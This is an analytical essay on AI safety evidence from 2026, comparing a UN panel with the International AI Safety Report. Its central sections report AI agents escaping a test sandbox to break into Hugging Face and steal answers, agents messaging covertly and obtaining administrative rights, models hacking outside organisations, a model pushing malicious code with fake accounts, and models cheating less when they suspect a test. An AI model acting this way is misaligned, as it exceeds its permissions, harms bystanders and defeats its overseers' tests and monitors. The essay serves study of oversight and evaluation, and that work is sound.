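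The UN panel's claim that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them is better supported. Models now get nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks, so these benchmarks cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves and choose which results to share with governments. The Report also found that testing has become harder, and the panel gives further reasons to believe it.

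The two bodies differ more on the evidence dilemma than their shared vocabulary suggests. The 2026 Report warned that acting early can entrench bad rules and that acting late can leave society exposed. The UN panel's executive summary includes only the second danger, that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. A later passage mentions deciding "with insufficient scientific grounding" but doesn't say what harm that could do. A reader who saw only this version of the dilemma would probably conclude that governments should hurry. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew that conclusion at the launch, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations (2026)).

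Still, the panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to get evidence sooner. These include incident reports, tracking after release, and tests in which models carry out tasks in realistic environments, though the panel says few organisations have invested enough in building them.

### Agents outside their test environments

The 2026 Report judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape human control. This is probably the safety-related finding that has held up worst.

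Part of the reason is the steady growth in what agents can do. The UN panel reproduces data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the length of software tasks that agents can complete. That length used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. A year at the faster rate would multiply it by about 6, compared with 3.5 at the slower rate. In 2025, agents could reliably complete half-hour tasks, and they completed tasks of two and a half hours half the time. Sixfold growth would raise those lengths to three hours and about 15 hours.

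The summer's incidents are a different kind of evidence, because nobody had asked the agents to operate outside a test. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous system had attacked it. Days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be sealed, with their usual safeguards removed. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to one of the problems instead of solving it. They were outside the test environment for several days before OpenAI noticed.

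The activity behind the attack had begun much earlier. A follow-up from the Center for AI Safety recounts an August talk by OpenAI researchers, who had found that agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages since May. It seems to have started when a researcher's mistake left one model without a file it needed, and the model asked others for it. OpenAI noticed on 4 July, when an outage revealed that agents had obtained administrative rights on company systems. It withdrew the rights and continued training, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

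OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic found that several Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, in cases going back to April. Meta then found that its models had done the same.

Bengio and colleagues had found some reassurance in how clumsily models misbehaved in experiments. Most of that reassurance is gone, because the agents at OpenAI succeeded at what they were trying to do and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case.

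However, the incidents did not meet the Report's definition of loss of control. The companies regained control without extreme effort, and the damage appears limited. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards and told the models to practise hacking, so the conditions were far from ordinary use. And a group of agents passing messages over two months is weaker evidence of sustained operation than one agent pursuing a plan for that long.

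The Report's three conditions for loss of control help show how much the incidents should change a sceptic's estimate of the risk. The incidents are evidence mainly about tendency, since the agents broke limits that nobody had told them to break. The hypothetical Expert A put tendency at 10% and the overall risk at 0.4%. If this expert raised tendency to 40% because of the summer's incidents, the overall risk would rise only to 1.6%. Someone who mostly doubted capability or opportunity could accept everything OpenAI disclosed and remain a sceptic, though the hacking should also reduce some of the doubt about capability.

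### When the test does the damage

The fourth case happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute. During its tests of hacking ability, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

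The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The whole field faces this trade-off, since realistic tests can hurt bystanders but sealed ones reveal less about what a model would do in the world. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. Governments that rely on such institutes for warnings should expect more interruptions like this, during which the paused tests cannot detect anything.

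Its researchers then reran the situation in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, but to a lesser degree.

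Mythos 5 showed a reverse form of evaluation awareness, in which it treated real people as part of a test and behaved worse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, since a model that can reason its way to treating real victims as imaginary is dangerous whether or not it believes they are.

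### How much is a good result worth?

Ordinary evaluation awareness has grown as well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

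A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary use would behave no differently there. The 96% is alarming only alongside evidence that suspicion changes behaviour, and until recently there was little such evidence for cheating on tasks. In November the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

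| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it is correct, the newer model is more honest than its predecessor and much harder to judge from a test.

The year's best news about alignment is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 3.3%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour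 in real use harder to predict.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that the model in Anthropic's test also suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, which nobody has established. If it misbehaved only in the other 4%, the measured rate of 3.1% would mean that it misbehaved in about 78% of those (3.1/0.04). The model's rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 78%.

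That is the worst case, not an estimate. If suspicion reduced misbehaviour about fivefold, as the added line did for Fable 5.2, the model would misbehave in about 2.7% of the scenarios in which it suspected a test and about 13% of the others. The published figure would then understate the problem fourfold, but Mythos 5.2 would still be far better than Mythos 5. The improvement is therefore probably real, though smaller than it looks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise evaluations.

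### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

The 2026 Report found that developers could not fully prevent even well-known kinds of harmful behaviour. Whether they will ever manage it depends largely on how well training carries over to situations it did not cover.

In May, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reported an encouraging result. After older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their misbehaviour fell to about zero on a quite different task, in which the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases very like the test was less useful, because it improved the test score but not the models' results in separate audits.

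Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026) gave a much gloomier account in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over further than others, and their own failure with test-like cases is an example of what Lindsey describes. Lindsey was also judging such training in general, while they reported what worked best in particular experiments. Fable 5.2 fits Lindsey's gloomier account. It hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks peralice built to elicit cheating, and its average rate across the set was about 10%, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring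 system, and peralice judged that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

The 2026 finding still stands. Developers cannot predict how far a model will generalise from its training, but they now have some evidence about which training is more likely to generalise. Teaching a model reasons seems to work better than drilling it on examples.

### Neurons with one job

Interpretability may have made more basic progress. One of the 2025 Report's reasons for doubting it was that each part of a network helps represent many different things. Two publications from autumn 2026 challenge this. Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted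 separately. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If this is true of leading models generally, researchers could study the parts a network already has, without first using another method to break it into artificial ones. That would remove one reason for doubt, but information can still be spread across many neurons, and knowing what each neuron does does not show what they do together. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of being understandable, the chance that all 20 are understandable is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

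Auditors would also need to check the model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. The UN panel notes that outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access than they usually get. The Report called these techniques "unreliable", and nothing published since February would justify a developer relying on them alone.

### Watching models at work

If training leaves gaps and tests can mislead, much depends on detecting a model's misbehavior as it happens. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor what another does and the reasoning it writes as it plans.

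Staff at the UK institute expected this to get harder. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere to describe how oversight was likely to erode without effective intervention. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

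The summer's incidents suggest what would be lost. Some of the agents at OpenAI wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond the scope of the test, then carried on. A monitor that read those notes might have raised the alarm weeks earlier. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of internal agents. The invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found are a harder problem, because a monitor may accept a bad excuse that sounds plausible. Even in its own tests, UK AISI treats the number of cheating attempts its monitor detects as a minimum.

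Defence-in-depth is still the practical strategy, but one of its newer layers is weakening while agents are doing more. Another layer, resistance to prompt injection, has become stronger.

### Less time, and one costly promise kept

Open-weight models have moved closer to the leading closed ones. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK institute now puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model.

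The year also produced better evidence about company frameworks, whose effectiveness the Report called uncertain. In August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might be the first to reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework. It suspended internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security standards and delayed its release. This was a bigger sacrifice than developers had made in 2025, when they only added filters to products that they went on to launch. But OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, and people outside the company were using a version of Astra by October. Because the delay lasted under three months, it is evidence that a framework can slow a company down but little evidence that it could stop one.

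Numerical assurance of safety has not progressed. The UN panel found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and Bengio said at the panel's launch that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both statements match the verdict of May 2024, though they concern much more powerful systems.

### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September Bengio published the speech he had given to the UN Security Council. He told its members that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He rejected the companies' argument that competition traps them, saying that their own choices created the race.

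He then recommended that governments license the most advanced AI as they do medicines and nuclear energy, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He also said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. Neither of the bodies he leads is allowed to make recommendations of this kind.

His description of the incidents is well supported. His claim that the dangers are "imminent" goes beyond anything in the Report, whose experts could not agree on whether the worst outcomes were plausible. "No convincing technical solutions" is fair if a solution means something that works reliably, but it leaves out the safeguards that improved.

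The demand for a demonstration of safety is the most far-reaching part of the speech, and the Report's findings show how hard it would be to meet. No developer can now provide a numerical guarantee, so requiring one would amount to a ban on training more powerful models. If regulators accepted a reasoned safety case instead, developers could carry on, and the rule's effect would depend on how sceptical the experts were and how much they could see. Bengio did not say which he meant, but he said he was confident that people can build AI that demonstrably stays under control.

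The year's events best support a more modest proposal, Bengio's call for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Anthropic's models had been getting into other organisations' systems since April, and the company looked for such incidents only after OpenAI had made its own case public.
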